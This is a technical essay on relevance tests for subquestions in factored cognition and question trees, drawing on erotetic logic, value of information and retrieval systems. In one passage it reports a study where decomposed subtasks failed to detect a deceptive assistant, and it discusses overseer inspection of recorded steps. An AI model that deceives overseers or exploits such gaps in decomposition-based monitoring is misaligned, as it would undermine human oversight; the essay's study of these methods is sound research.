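# Relevance tests in question decomposition and the case for exploratory subquestions

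## Question trees, their workers and the idea of a stepping stone

Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting it into small questions that separate people or AI models can each answer quickly. Ought, a non-profit research group, describes "many small and mostly independent tasks" in its primer *Factored Cognition*. The splitting produces a tree, with a root question at the top and layers of subquestions beneath it. Each worker, human or machine, handles one question and asks only for what will help answer it. AI safety researchers became interested because a person can inspect small written steps one at a time, which is much harder to do with the inside of a large neural network.

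The rule that workers ask only for what helps means that a worker must see the use of an answer before asking for it. Workers may therefore miss results that are useful only in combination with something nobody has found yet.

### A root question and its parts

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, work through an example that suits the purpose well: which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better? Two levels of their decomposition, slightly shortened, look like this:

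- Compare the usefulness of the two designs.
  - Which needs does each design serve well or poorly?
  - What capacity will the system have, and how many people will use it?
  - How often will it break down or run late, and how fast will it be?
- Compare the total cost.
  - What are the non-financial costs, such as disruption during building?
  - What will construction cost?
  - What will maintenance cost over time?
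  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- Search for risks or problems in each design that deserve a closer look.

Workers can start at once on the questions one level further down. For construction costs, one worker finds comparable projects and estimates what they cost, and another works out how this project differs from them. A worker at each level then combines the answers from the level below. This takes value judgements as well as facts, since a worker with an estimate of waiting times must still decide how much a shorter wait is worth.

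Christiano and his co-authors require only that a subquestion's answer help "at all", however inefficient the decomposition is. Their search for risks is also open-ended. Nobody can list the risks beforehand, but the purpose of the search is clear. A subquestion can therefore have an obvious purpose even if its answer is unpredictable.

### What a worker sees and does

Ought (2018), the transcript of a talk about its factored cognition project, gives the fullest early description of the worker's job. Each question gets a workspace, a small private record. The worker in it can reply to the question, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opens a new workspace with a different worker.

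Each workspace comes with a budget, which the worker divides among the subquestions. This keeps the tree finite, but it also means that a question asked out of curiosity leaves less for the others. If the worker on transit costs has, say, 40 units and gives 5 to a question of no evident use, the workers estimating construction and maintenance have 35 to share.

Each worker has an isolated workspace and knows nothing about the tree except their own question and the answers to their subquestions. Workers can communicate only through these written questions and answers. Ought suggested a limit of about 15 minutes per worker. Together, the isolation and the time limit prevent anyone from spending days building up an understanding of the problem that an overseer can't see.

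Those channels would be very narrow if workers could send only plain text. A question about why a novel's protagonist crashed the car, for example, couldn't include the whole novel. Ought's solution was the pointer, a reference inside a message to another message or to a large body of data, which the receiving worker can open if necessary. With pointers, a worker can pass on a book or a list of ten thousand items without having read it. Much of the work then resembles programming. One worker may only apply an instruction to every item on a list, without knowing what the list is about.

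Engineers have since built similar arrangements for language models. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long prompt outside the model. The model examines the prompt by writing code and can call itself on pieces of the text. They report handling inputs more than ten times longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) have a model call itself on subtasks in isolated contexts. They prove that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each subtask needs exponentially less active context than ordinary step-by-step generation.

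A remark in the 2018 talk points the same way as that proof but doesn't go as far. Ought observed that a tree of workspaces can run any algorithm, so if the tree fails on a problem, the workers must have been unable to assemble the right program from short tasks. A good decomposition may exist that the workers have no way of finding. The objection about stepping stones concerns how workers find a decomposition, not whether one exists.

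### Copies consulting copies

Amplification makes a worker more capable by letting it delegate to copies of the same kind of worker. After one amplification step, a person has a few assistants. Repeating the step gives those assistants their own assistants, and the result is an amplification tree, or question tree for short.

The ideal case is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person is therefore consulting a copy of themselves, who is consulting another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build this, but researchers use it to define a target, roughly what someone would conclude with unlimited help from equally careful assistants.

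Even finite trees can grow too large to work through by hand. Ought put the growth at 2 to the power n for n steps of amplification. In the simplest case, where every worker above the bottom level asks two subquestions, ten steps make 2,047 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, that is about 512 hours of labour, which a determined organisation could pay for. Twenty steps make 2,097,151 workspaces, or some 60 years of work around the clock. Automating nine tenths of the individual actions would still leave over 200,000 workspaces' worth to do by hand. Ought also concluded, without this arithmetic, that a machine has to replace whole subtrees.

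Distillation trains a fast model to give the answers that the whole tree would have given, so nobody ever runs the large tree in full. In the procedure Christiano and his co-authors describe, a person receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help, and the current model answers it. After a fixed number of such exchanges, the person writes a final answer. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, so that the procedure can run many times without tiring the person. The main model then trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers. Its answers are random at first and don't help the person. Once it has learned to answer easy questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it learns next. If all goes well, it ends up approximating a team far too large to assemble.

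Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the person. The method did almost as well as ordinary training on correct answers. It consulted the algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, while ordinary training used tens of millions of labelled examples. The experiments tested learning from a known decomposition, and the paper says they don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. OpenAI's announcement for general readers, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), also calls the idea very preliminary.

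The algorithm for the shortest-path problem includes a little undirected search. To find a good first step, it sometimes uses a subquestion that returns a random neighbouring point, compares that point with the best candidate so far, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. Amplification can therefore include undirected questions. But here the algorithm uses the random point immediately, and the comparison shows whether it was useful, whereas the difficult cases have no such quick check.

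Rules about subquestions also affect the trained model. Christiano and his co-authors note that the training questions must cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about. If workers never ask a certain kind of question, the designer has little reason to include it in the training set, and the model may never learn to answer it.

### Why researchers wanted small, recorded steps

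Most AI training scores only a system's outputs, so its methods are whatever the training happens to instil. Ought argued that this makes it hard to become confident that a system is aligned, meaning that "all its cognitive work is actually directed towards solving the tasks" it should help with. A good score on outputs cannot establish this, because it is weak evidence of what the system was trying to do.

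Each step in a question tree is short and recorded, so a person can inspect it and endorse it or refuse to. A bad outcome would have to come from a sequence of steps that people endorsed. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" but a much better place to start.

Distillation weakens the argument somewhat. Ought explained in notes appended to the talk that the trained model reproduces the tree's answers and discards its steps, so someone still has to check that the model's behaviour is faithful to the tree. In the same notes, Ought narrows the term "factored cognition" to the research question of whether, and how, people can break complex thinking into small meaningful pieces. That question is still unsettled. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension tasks but failed completely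 at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about but lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. This failure is a reason for caution about loosening the link between subquestions and the root question, since the link was already too loose in that case.

Ought's phrase about cognitive work can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a worker who asks an odd question in the sincere hope of helping with the root question is directing work at the task. On the second, work counts as directed only if someone can explain how it helps. Ought's wording fits the first reading better, because it ties alignment to what a system is trying to do. However, an overseer cannot see sincerity in the record, where a purposeful detour may look identical to an aimless one, so a cautious designer tends towards the second reading.

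### Stepping stones and deceptive objectives

The case for exploratory subquestions comes largely from evolutionary computation, in which a program generates many candidate solutions, scores them, and makes variations on the best. The score usually measures closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that such a score may fail to reward stepping stones, which are intermediate results that make the goal reachable but need not resemble it.

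Lehman and Stanley's everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the direct way to get free, but it doesn't work. The wearer has to push the fingers together first, which seems to make matters worse. Measuring progress by the distance between the fingers would therefore score the correct move below the useless one. A measure that ranks steps leading to the goal below steps leading to a dead end is a deceptive objective. The fault lies in the measure, not in the goal of getting free. They also showed the effect in simulated robots, including some in mazes whose dead ends ran close to the exit.

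Rewarding the right intermediate steps one after another can sometimes overcome deception. This requires knowing what the steps are, and Lehman and Stanley warn that for ambitious goals they may be "difficult or impossible" to determine in advance.

The analogy between robots and question trees is looser than it first appears. The robots' scoring function measures the result of an attempt, whereas a worker in a tree judges a question before anyone has answered it, and can reason while doing so. Someone who understands woven tubes can explain why pushing inwards will help, and so can see that "what happens if I push?" is relevant. A worker can therefore accept a subquestion that looks like a step backwards if they see the connection, and the problem arises only when nobody can see it.

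An invented case from the transit tree shows how that might happen. A worker estimating the interest the city will pay on its debt notices in the accounts that the city has repaired the same street three times in ten years. She could ask why, but the answer would not help her estimate interest rates, and in her isolated workspace she has never seen the two designs. If the ground there is sinking and one design puts a tunnel under it, that question would be worth more than everything else in her branch. A defender of strict relevance can reply that whoever estimates construction costs ought to ask about the ground anyway. That may be true in this case, but the disagreement depends on how often a directly relevant question would lead to the same discovery, and on whether the workers would think to ask it.

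Ought described a related difficulty in a 2018 talk. Someone who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually solved many easier ones and picked up concepts along the way without knowing where they would be needed. The speaker called such problems particularly challenging for factored cognition and said it was not entirely clear to him how a series of workers with 15 minutes each could replace that kind of learning.

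Neither Ought's talk nor the 2018 paper gives a formal test of relevance. Both describe workers as asking subquestions that help, and assume that a worker can recognise beforehand which ones will. The objection to this assumption is that workers who ask only subquestions that visibly help with their current question will not collect results whose use becomes visible only later. If the root question depends on such a result, a bigger budget or a deeper tree will not supply it, because no worker has a reason to ask for it.

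A designer has to decide whether some workers should be free to ask exploratory subquestions, which are ones that no one can yet explain how to use in answering the root question. If so, the designer also has to preserve the tree's original appeal, which is that an overseer can trace who asked for each piece of work and why, see what resources it used and what happened to the answer, and stop it.

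## How a worker judges whether a subquestion is relevant

A worker starts with a question, a budget and any background facts supplied with it. She thinks of possible subquestions, judges whether each is relevant to the question, and spends budget on those that pass. When an answer comes back, she judges again. In Ought's design, every action creates a new version of the workspace, so each round of judging starts with a little more knowledge than the last. A subquestion that seemed irrelevant at first can pass after a single reply.

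The worker has to judge whether a subquestion is relevant before she knows its answer, so she considers a range of possible answers. The three tests described below differ in what they require of that range. None of them helps with subquestions she hasn't thought of.

### Why workers need a test

The most obvious reason to judge relevance is that it saves work. Suppose every worker above the bottom level thinks of five subquestions and asks them all. A tree with four levels below the root then has 781 workspaces, which take about 195 hours at 15 minutes each. If every worker drops two of the five, the tree has 121 workspaces and takes about 30 hours. Rejecting two in five subquestions saves almost 85% of the work because each rejection also removes all the questions that would have descended from it.

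Irrelevant answers also get in the way of relevant ones. Kang and Li (2026) measured this in *DeFT-RAG*, a system that answers questions by searching a collection of documents, using 92 test questions and GPT-4o-mini, a small, old language model. Given the five best-matching passages, the model had all the information it needed for 62% of the questions and answered 62% correctly. Given ten passages, it had all the information it needed for 88%, but accuracy rose only to 63%. When Kang and Li kept only the needed passages from those ten, accuracy rose to 79%. This is evidence by analogy, since the irrelevant material was retrieved passages rather than answers to subquestions. Kang and Li also identified the needed passages using the benchmark's labels, which no worker has.

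The last reason to test subquestions for relevance is that doing so leaves a record. If every subquestion had to pass a test, an overseer can look at any workspace and see why someone thought it was worth opening. How much the overseer learns from this depends on the test.

### The narrowing test

The strictest of the three comes from erotetic logic, the logic of questions. Wiśniewski (2001), in *Questions and Inferences*, asks when one question properly arises from another, and calls the relation erotetic implication. His definition uses the set of direct answers to a question, meaning the possible answers that say just enough to settle it. Write dQ for the direct answers to the question in hand, dQ₁ for those to the proposed subquestion, and X for the background statements the worker accepts. Then Q implies Q₁ on the basis of X if and only if both of these conditions hold:

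- **Soundness.** For every answer A in dQ, the truth of A and of everything in X guarantees that dQ₁ contains a true answer.
- **Narrowing.** For every answer B in dQ₁, some non-empty proper subset Y of dQ exists such that the truth of B and of everything in X guarantees that Y contains a true answer.

"Guarantees" here means "logically implies", and a proper subset leaves out at least one member of the full set. The narrowing condition therefore requires that every possible reply to the subquestion let the worker cross at least one item off her list.

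In one of Wiśniewski's examples, Andrew has left for Paris, London or Moscow. The questioner knows that he left in the morning or the evening, that a morning departure means Paris or London, and that an evening departure means Moscow. "Did he leave in the morning or the evening?" passes because "morning" eliminates Moscow and "evening" eliminates Paris and London. But if the choice is between Chicago and New York, "Did he leave for the US?" fails because "yes" eliminates neither.

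Whether a subquestion is relevant depends on what the worker already knows. "How old is Peter?" helps answer "How old is Andrew?" only if the worker knows that the two men are the same age. Two workers with the same question but different background facts can therefore correctly disagree about whether a subquestion is relevant.

The test is strictest when the worker's question has only two possible answers. Each non-empty proper subset then contains just one answer, so every possible reply to the subquestion has to settle the question. Most useful evidence doesn't do that by itself, so the test excludes it. For example, a worker who must say whether the city can afford a tunnel may ask whether the ground is soft only if "soft" and "firm" would each decide the issue alone.

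Wiśniewski also acknowledges that some questions, particularly why-questions and how-questions, may have no definite set of direct answers. The test cannot handle those. It also ignores how much effort a subquestion takes and how likely each possibility is, so a subquestion that takes enormous effort to answer passes if each reply eliminates one far-fetched possibility. A designer would probably want to modify the test before using it. Its merit is that it is exact enough to prove things about, including what happens when several relevant steps follow one another.

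### The one-step value test

Decision theory offers a test that deals in probabilities and costs. The value of information is the amount by which a person expects to do better by learning an answer before choosing. If the worker can choose among options *a*, each with a worth *u(a)*, and the subquestion has possible answers *b*, then

V = Σ P(b) · max E[u(a) | b] − max E[u(a)]

where the sum runs over the answers and each maximum over the options. The first part is what she expects to achieve if she hears the answer and then picks the best option. The second is the best she can expect if she picks now. She asks the subquestion if V is greater than its cost.

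In an invented example, a worker is choosing between two transit designs for a city. Design A will bring a net benefit of $100 million. Design B will bring $130 million if the ground is firm, which she thinks has a probability of 60%, and $40 million if it is soft. Design B is worth 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 40 = $94 million on average, so without further information she would choose A. If she finds out about the ground first, she can choose B when it is firm and A when it is soft, for an average of 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 100 = $118 million. Asking about the ground is therefore worth $18 million, and a survey passes the test if it costs less than that.

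All of that value comes from one of the two answers. If the ground turns out to be soft, the worker does what she would have done anyway. A subquestion can pass the test even if some of its possible answers are useless, as long as the useful ones are likely enough and valuable enough to make up for them.

It also accepts evidence that only shifts the odds. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A well-calibrated forecaster at 50% expects a score of 0.25. If the answer to a subquestion is equally likely to move her to 70% or 30%, her expected score falls to 0.21. Neither answer would rule out an outcome, so the subquestion fails the narrowing test, but it may still be well worth asking.

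The one-step value test is usually more permissive than the narrowing test, but it can reject a question that narrows the possibilities if answering it would take too many resources.

The calculation is "one-step" because it assumes that the worker hears this answer and then decides. It leaves out the value of any further question the answer might suggest, and of any second fact that would make this one useful. Much of the case for exploratory subquestions rests on that omission. The calculation also needs numbers that workers seldom have. Someone who checks maintenance records four levels down cannot say how many dollars her answer is worth to the city. At best she can say how much it would improve the estimate she was asked to make.

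### The stated-route test

A designer can ask the worker for a sentence instead of numbers. Before starting on a subquestion, the worker has to complete a sentence like "If the answer were X, I would change Y in my reply, because Z." The subquestion counts as relevant if the worker can name one possible answer and one use for it.

In the transit example, the question about the repeatedly repaired street passes the test for a worker estimating construction costs, because she can write, "If the ground there is sinking, I would raise the estimate for the tunnel, because soft ground needs more support." The same question fails for the worker studying the city's debts, because she cannot complete the sentence.

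Requiring a worker to write down a use for the answer is the loosest of the three tests. A worker who has shown that a subquestion narrows the possibilities, or that its expected value exceeds its cost, can already name such a use. But a subquestion can also pass when the use is unlikely, or when pursuing it would cost more than it's worth. The designer therefore has to limit spending separately, through the budget.

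A fluent language model can probably also invent a plausible route for almost any question, so the test depends on the judgment of whoever reads it. But it gives the overseer a reason in plain words, which is easier to dispute than a number.

### Relevant at every step, irrelevant to the root

All three tests compare a subquestion with the question directly above it. In a tree of isolated workspaces, that is the only comparison a worker can make. Relevance to the root is then something everyone assumes and nobody checks. A chain from the transit tree might run as follows:

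1. Which of the two transit designs is better?
2. How often will design A break down?
3. How often do trains of the model that design A uses break down?
4. How trustworthy are the fault records of the city that runs most of those trains?
5. Did that city change its definition of a fault when it bought new software?

Each question helps answer the one before it. If the definition changed, the older records are not comparable with the newer ones. Without the older records, the estimate for the trains changes, and so does the estimate for design A. A worker at any point in the chain could honestly explain in writing how her question helps answer its parent question.

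Suppose design B uses the same trains. None of these workers knows this, because a separate branch of the tree is estimating how often design B will break down, in a workspace they cannot see. Whatever the trains' failure rate is, it counts equally against both designs and doesn't change how they compare. The entire investigation of trains, records and software therefore cannot affect the answer to the root question, even though these workers all did their jobs properly.

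Exact cancellation is an extreme case, but an answer's influence can also weaken at each level. Suppose each answer has an even chance of making a noticeable difference to the question above it, independently of the others. The answer about the definition of a fault is four levels below the top question, so its chance of making a difference there is one in sixteen. The worker deciding whether to ask for that definition sees only the question directly above, where the chance is one in two.

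The same gap appears in the logic of questions, because erotetic implication is not transitive: Q may imply Q₁, and Q₁ may imply Q₂, without Q implying Q₂. Wiśniewski (2004) uses this property in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction*. Suppose the main question is whether two statements q and r are both true. "Is q true?" fails the narrowing test because "yes" leaves the matter open. Wiśniewski therefore inserts an intermediate question, "Which of q and r are true?", which has four possible answers. This question passes because each answer settles the main question. "Is q true?" then passes against the intermediate question, since either reply eliminates two of the four answers. Wiśniewski requires each auxiliary question to follow from some earlier question in the plan, not necessarily from the main one.

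Unfortunately, the same manoeuvre can also admit irrelevant subquestions. One of Wiśniewski's own examples of an unhelpful question is "Is Andrew married?", asked by someone who wants to know whether Andrew is a logician. Suppose we insert "Is Andrew a logician, and is he married?" between the two. The inserted question passes because each of its four answers settles whether he is a logician. "Is Andrew married?" then passes as a subquestion of the inserted question, because "yes" and "no" each eliminate two of the four answers. By the definition, this works for any pair of yes/no questions, so even the strictest of the three tests can admit an irrelevant subquestion in two steps if it is applied one edge at a time.

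Logicians have two ways to stop this, and neither suits a question tree very well. The first is to require every answer to the subquestion to completely settle the question above it. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for Defeasible Erotetic Inferences* (Millson, 2018) restricts its system to this "regular" form of erotetic implication because it is transitive, so if each step in a chain is relevant, the last question is relevant to the first. But this requirement excludes subquestions that only partly answer the question above. "What will construction cost?" would fail as a subquestion of "Which design costs less overall?", because maintenance costs matter too.

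The alternative is to examine the whole path. Wiśniewski singles out plans in which the conclusion follows from all the statements gathered along the way but not from any smaller set of them. A plan that includes Andrew's marriage fails this test because the conclusion follows without it. Wiśniewski can check this in advance because his plans set out a branch for every possible reply before anyone asks a question. But a question tree grows as the answers arrive, so an overseer can see that a path was unnecessary only after the workers have followed it.

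A less formal remedy is to show the root question to whoever chooses the subquestions. Several recent systems do this, although it gives up some of the isolation that Ought wanted.

### What builders tell their models

In these systems the relevance test is mostly a few lines in a prompt, the written instructions given to a language model. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EMIR²*, built a system that searches an AI agent's memory of long past conversations. Kang and Li's system handles questions that require facts from several documents in sequence. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had models split questions about future events into smaller forecasts. Their instructions differ as follows:

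| System | What a subquestion must do | Who sees the root question | Reason the model must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Complement the others and add no information need unrelated to the root | The model, at every stage | Whether the subquestion is required; in later rounds, what is still missing |
| Kang and Li | Find the next missing piece needed for the root | The model that writes the subquestions | None |
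| Bosse and colleagues | Be useful for the final forecast and have an uncertain answer | The model that writes the subquestions, but not those that answer them | None |

Liu and colleagues use the strictest wording. Their model first decides whether to split the question, with instructions not to when in doubt. If it does, it writes two to four subquestions and marks a subquestion as required only if the root question cannot be answered without it. After each round of searching, it checks the evidence against the root question as well as the subquestions, so a chain of subquestions is unlikely to drift from the root question.

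Liu and colleagues are more lenient about where the model looks. When evidence is missing, the model picks up to five stored memories and searches their surroundings. The instructions favour memories that may lead to something useful, even if they don't bear on the answer themselves. Liu and colleagues explain that a complex question may depend on intermediate evidence with no direct relevance to it. Before answering, the model scores everything it has found by how well it supports an answer to the root question, and gives no credit for being on the same topic. The method thus allows a little undirected searching between two strict checks, within a fixed number of rounds.

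The forecasting prompt comes closest to a one-step value test. Bosse and colleagues ask for subquestions with "high entropy", meaning that the answer should not be nearly certain in advance. This excludes questions whose answers a forecaster could have predicted, since she would learn nothing from them, but it doesn't exclude irrelevant questions. The result of a fair coin toss is as uncertain as the answer to a yes/no question can be, yet it is useless for almost every forecast. Such questions have to be excluded by the separate instruction that subquestions serve the final forecast, and the prompt leaves the model to judge whether they do without a calculation.

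Bosse and colleagues tried this on 500 questions. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data. They call the improvement significant in their abstract, although it falls slightly short of the customary 95%. The version with subquestions also used extra research done about two days later. Nobody compared these subquestions with others chosen by a looser or stricter rule, so the experiment is evidence about splitting questions and researching the parts, not about the relevance test.

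A formula can replace some of the wording of a relevance test. Xu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Meets Query Planning*, break a question into minimal queries and label each pair as parent and child, siblings, or unrelated. They then choose a tree using a cost formula that includes its size, its depth and how similar its text is in meaning to the original question. Comparing the whole tree with the original question guards directly against drift, but similarity is a poor substitute for usefulness. "How old is Peter?" helps answer "How old is Andrew?" if the two men are the same age, but the two questions are equally similar if they are not.

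The same prompt can produce different relevance tests in different models. Liu and colleagues ran the same retrieval procedure with two models controlling it, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small model split 14.5% of questions into parts in one category and 3.7% in the other, while the larger model split 42.6% and 12.8%. The larger model also needed fewer rounds of searching and scored two to three points higher. It corrected 31 wrong answers and made 16 right ones wrong. Changing the model may therefore change which subquestions get asked.

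Models also don't always follow instructions about what to ask. Kang and Li tell their model not to ask about anything that depends on a description it hasn't yet resolved. In one test, the question was who sent naval ships to the body of water joining the Atlantic and the sea where the Rhine ends. The model should have started with the Rhine, but it asked about the ships first, using only a vague description of the water, and happened to get the right answer, Caesar. A second model, which decides when the evidence is sufficient, kept the search going until it had identified the North Sea and the English Channel. Because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, a system that depends on that instruction needs a separate check.

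Kang and Li's prompt instructs the model to reply with only the next question. This keeps its output short, at an average of 33 words or word fragments per root question, but the model doesn't explain why it asks each subquestion. That hardly matters in a search of at most six steps, because an overseer can read the subquestions beside the root and work out what each was for. An overseer who opens one workspace among thousands in a deep tree would have to judge the subquestion's purpose from its wording alone.

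## Which useful subquestions the relevance test rejects

A relevance test can reject a subquestion whose answer would have helped. The simplest case involves two facts that are useful only together.

### Two facts that are useless apart

Suppose a worker has to say whether passengers in a new transit system will face a step between the train and the platform. The train floors and the platforms may each be high or low, and there will be a step if exactly one of the two is high, a relation logicians call "exclusive or." Call "the trains have high floors" X and "the platforms are high" Y. The worker thinks that each statement is as likely to be true as false, and that learning whether one is true would not change her estimate of the other.

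She scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 0.05 for each subquestion she asks. With no information she can only guess, so she expects to score 0.5. Learning whether the trains have high or low floors doesn't improve her guess, because there will be a step if the platforms are at the other height, which is an even chance in either case.

| What the worker asks | Expected score | Gain over guessing | Cost | Net gain |
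|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Y only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The one-step value test evaluates each answer by itself. It rejects both X and Y because each has a gain of 0 and a cost of 0.05. The worker therefore guesses and misses a net gain of 0.40. A bigger budget would not help, since her current one already covers both questions.

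The narrowing test also rejects both, because no single reply eliminates "step" or "no step". This case is therefore harder than Wiśniewski's question about whether two statements are both true, which a "no" about either statement would answer.

Measuring progress more finely doesn't help either. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use exclusive or as a counterexample in their work on choosing which sensors to read. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The worker starts with one bit of uncertainty about the step, still has one after learning either height alone, and has none after learning both.

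But once she knows X, Y is worth 0.5. If she had already known the height of the train floors, she would have asked about the platforms right away. Both questions fail the relevance test only because neither has any value when asked first.

### Asking about the pair

Wiśniewski got around this problem with an intermediate question, and the worker can do the same by asking, "How high are the train floors and the platforms?" Any answer settles whether there will be a step, so the question passes the narrowing test. It also passes the one-step value test, because its gain of 0.5 exceeds its cost of 0.10.

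Another worker receives the question about the two heights and scores 1 if she reports both correctly. She would be right a quarter of the time by guessing. Learning X raises that to a half, and then learning Y raises it to certainty. Each subquestion is worth far more than 0.05, so both pass here, although they failed at the level above.

The second worker counts finding one of the two heights as progress, but one height alone is worthless to the worker who asked for both. If the second worker's budget runs out at that point, the tree has spent 0.05 and the answer about the step is still a guess. A worker who asks about a pair should therefore provide enough budget for both halves or not ask at all.

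The intermediate question works because the first worker knows how the two heights determine whether there is a step. The same knowledge lets her pass the stated-route test without an intermediate question. She can write, "If the trains have high floors, I would answer 'no step' once I knew that the platforms were high too, because a step needs different heights." This use of the answer depends on a second answer, but the test requires only a possible use.

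Suppose instead that she doesn't know the rule. The floor height is then one of many facts about the trains, like the colour of the seats, and she has no reason to combine it with a fact about platforms. All three tests reject the question, and she has no way of knowing which intermediate question to ask. So the serious difficulty with exclusive or is that workers may not know how the facts combine. A designer can fix the arithmetic by letting workers value several subquestions together, but this only helps workers who know which ones to group.

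### Evidence too weak to change a decision

Two answers can also be useful together but worthless separately because each is too weak to change the decision alone. Suppose a worker must say whether the ground under a proposed tunnel is firm, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that it is. A soil test gives the right result 75% of the time. One bad result would lower her estimate to 57%, and she would still say "firm". Since one test cannot change her answer, its one-step value is zero. Two bad results would lower her estimate to 31%, and she would say "soft". Two tests together raise her chance of being right from 80% to just over 86%, so they are worth buying if they cost, say, 0.02 each.

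Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that this can happen even in simple models where every piece of evidence is an independent symptom of one underlying cause. They explain that it may take several observations to justify a change of action.

*Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search* (Nelson, Meder and Jones, 2018) gives a more surprising example. A biologist wants to know which of two places a specimen came from, and thinks the chances are 70% and 30%. Test A would raise her chance of naming the right place to 78.6%. Test E would leave it at 70%, so the one-step value test would reject E if it cost anything. But if she has two specimens from the same place and can test each once, starting with E gives her an 87.1% chance of being right. Picking the more valuable test at each step means starting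 with A, which gives her 84.6%. Starting with E is better because one of its results occurs only at the likelier place, so using E on both specimens and not seeing that result in either is strong evidence for the other place.

A designer can make the test accept many such questions by changing what counts as an improvement. If the worker at the tunnel reports a probability instead of a verdict, a single soil test improves her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13. Test E reduces the biologist's uncertainty by more than twice as much as test A. Nelson and his co-authors ran about 4.4 million random problems like the biologist's. Choosing the first test by immediate accuracy missed the best one in 7.0% of them, and choosing by reduction in uncertainty missed it in 3.1%. They also describe a simulated task about working out causes and effects. After about six questions, choosing questions by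 reduction in uncertainty earned more points than choosing them by expected gain in points.

Crediting workers for better probabilities is therefore an easy way to make the one-step value test less short-sighted. It doesn't help with the step at the platform, because learning only one of the two heights leaves the probability at exactly 50%.

Economists have studied a more general form of the problem since 1984, when Radner and Stiglitz found that a very small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. As *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains, free information never makes a decision-maker worse off, so if the first small amount is worth nothing and the whole is worth something, the returns must increase somewhere in between. Someone who buys information in very small amounts, and requires each one to be worth its price, would therefore never buy the first.

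The scope of this result is less clear. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (Chade and Schlee, 2002) points out that the original proof assumes a finite number of possible situations and signals, and finds conditions that don't require this. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on how the information is structured, not on what the decision-maker wants. But *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that one natural way of measuring the amount of information gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does.

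The designer of a question tree has some control over the size of the requests workers can make. If the smallest thing a worker can ask for is one soil test, she may never ask for any. If she can ask for a survey of the whole route, she judges the value of the survey, and the problem may not arise. Ought's limit of 15 minutes per worker encourages small requests, although a worker can still make a large one and leave others to divide it.

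### Symptoms and ingredients

In some problems, it is safe to judge subquestions one at a time. Krause and Guestrin's 2012 paper proves that the reduction in uncertainty has diminishing returns if the observations are independent once the thing of interest is known. Noisy thermometers in the same room with unrelated errors are an example. Together, their readings never reduce uncertainty by more than the sum of their separate reductions. So if no reading reduces uncertainty by itself, the whole collection doesn't either, and a worker can reject them all without losing anything.

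When observations have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, repeatedly choosing the most informative remaining observation achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction in uncertainty for that number of observations.

The two heights at the platform don't meet the condition. If someone told the worker that there was a step, she could work out one height from the other. The heights are ingredients of the answer, whereas thermometer readings are symptoms of it. A designer can often tell whether a set of subquestions will collect ingredients or symptoms. Diagnosing why a train broke down mostly involves symptoms. Question trees often split a design into parts and ask about each one, which produces ingredients.

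Most subquestions whose answers must be combined are still useful alone. An estimate of construction cost improves an estimate of total cost, even if nobody has looked at maintenance yet. The risk of rejecting a useful subquestion is greatest when one fact reverses the meaning of another, as platform height does for the height of train floors.

### What it costs to look further ahead

Suppose the worker doesn't know which facts combine, and decides to value every combination. With 100 candidate subquestions there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and 3,921,225 sets of four. At one second each, the pairs take 83 minutes, the sets of three take 45 hours and the sets of four take 45 days. In 15 minutes, the worker could value every pair among at most 42 candidates, or every set of three among at most 18.

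A computer can check faster, but speed isn't the only difficulty. Krause and Guestrin (2014) give an efficient method for choosing the best set of observations when the variables form a chain, where each is directly related only to its neighbours, like a room's hourly temperatures. They tested it on finding the edges of certain regions in DNA, with an expert who could label individual positions. With six labels, their method made 25% fewer errors than a method that chose one label at a time.

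They call the problem "wildly intractable" for networks only slightly more complicated than chains. It belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be much harder than the NP-complete problems, which have no known efficient solution. Even calculating the value of one given set of observations can be infeasible. These results concern the worst case. They also assume that someone has already listed all the variables and their probabilities, but a worker in a question tree has no such list.

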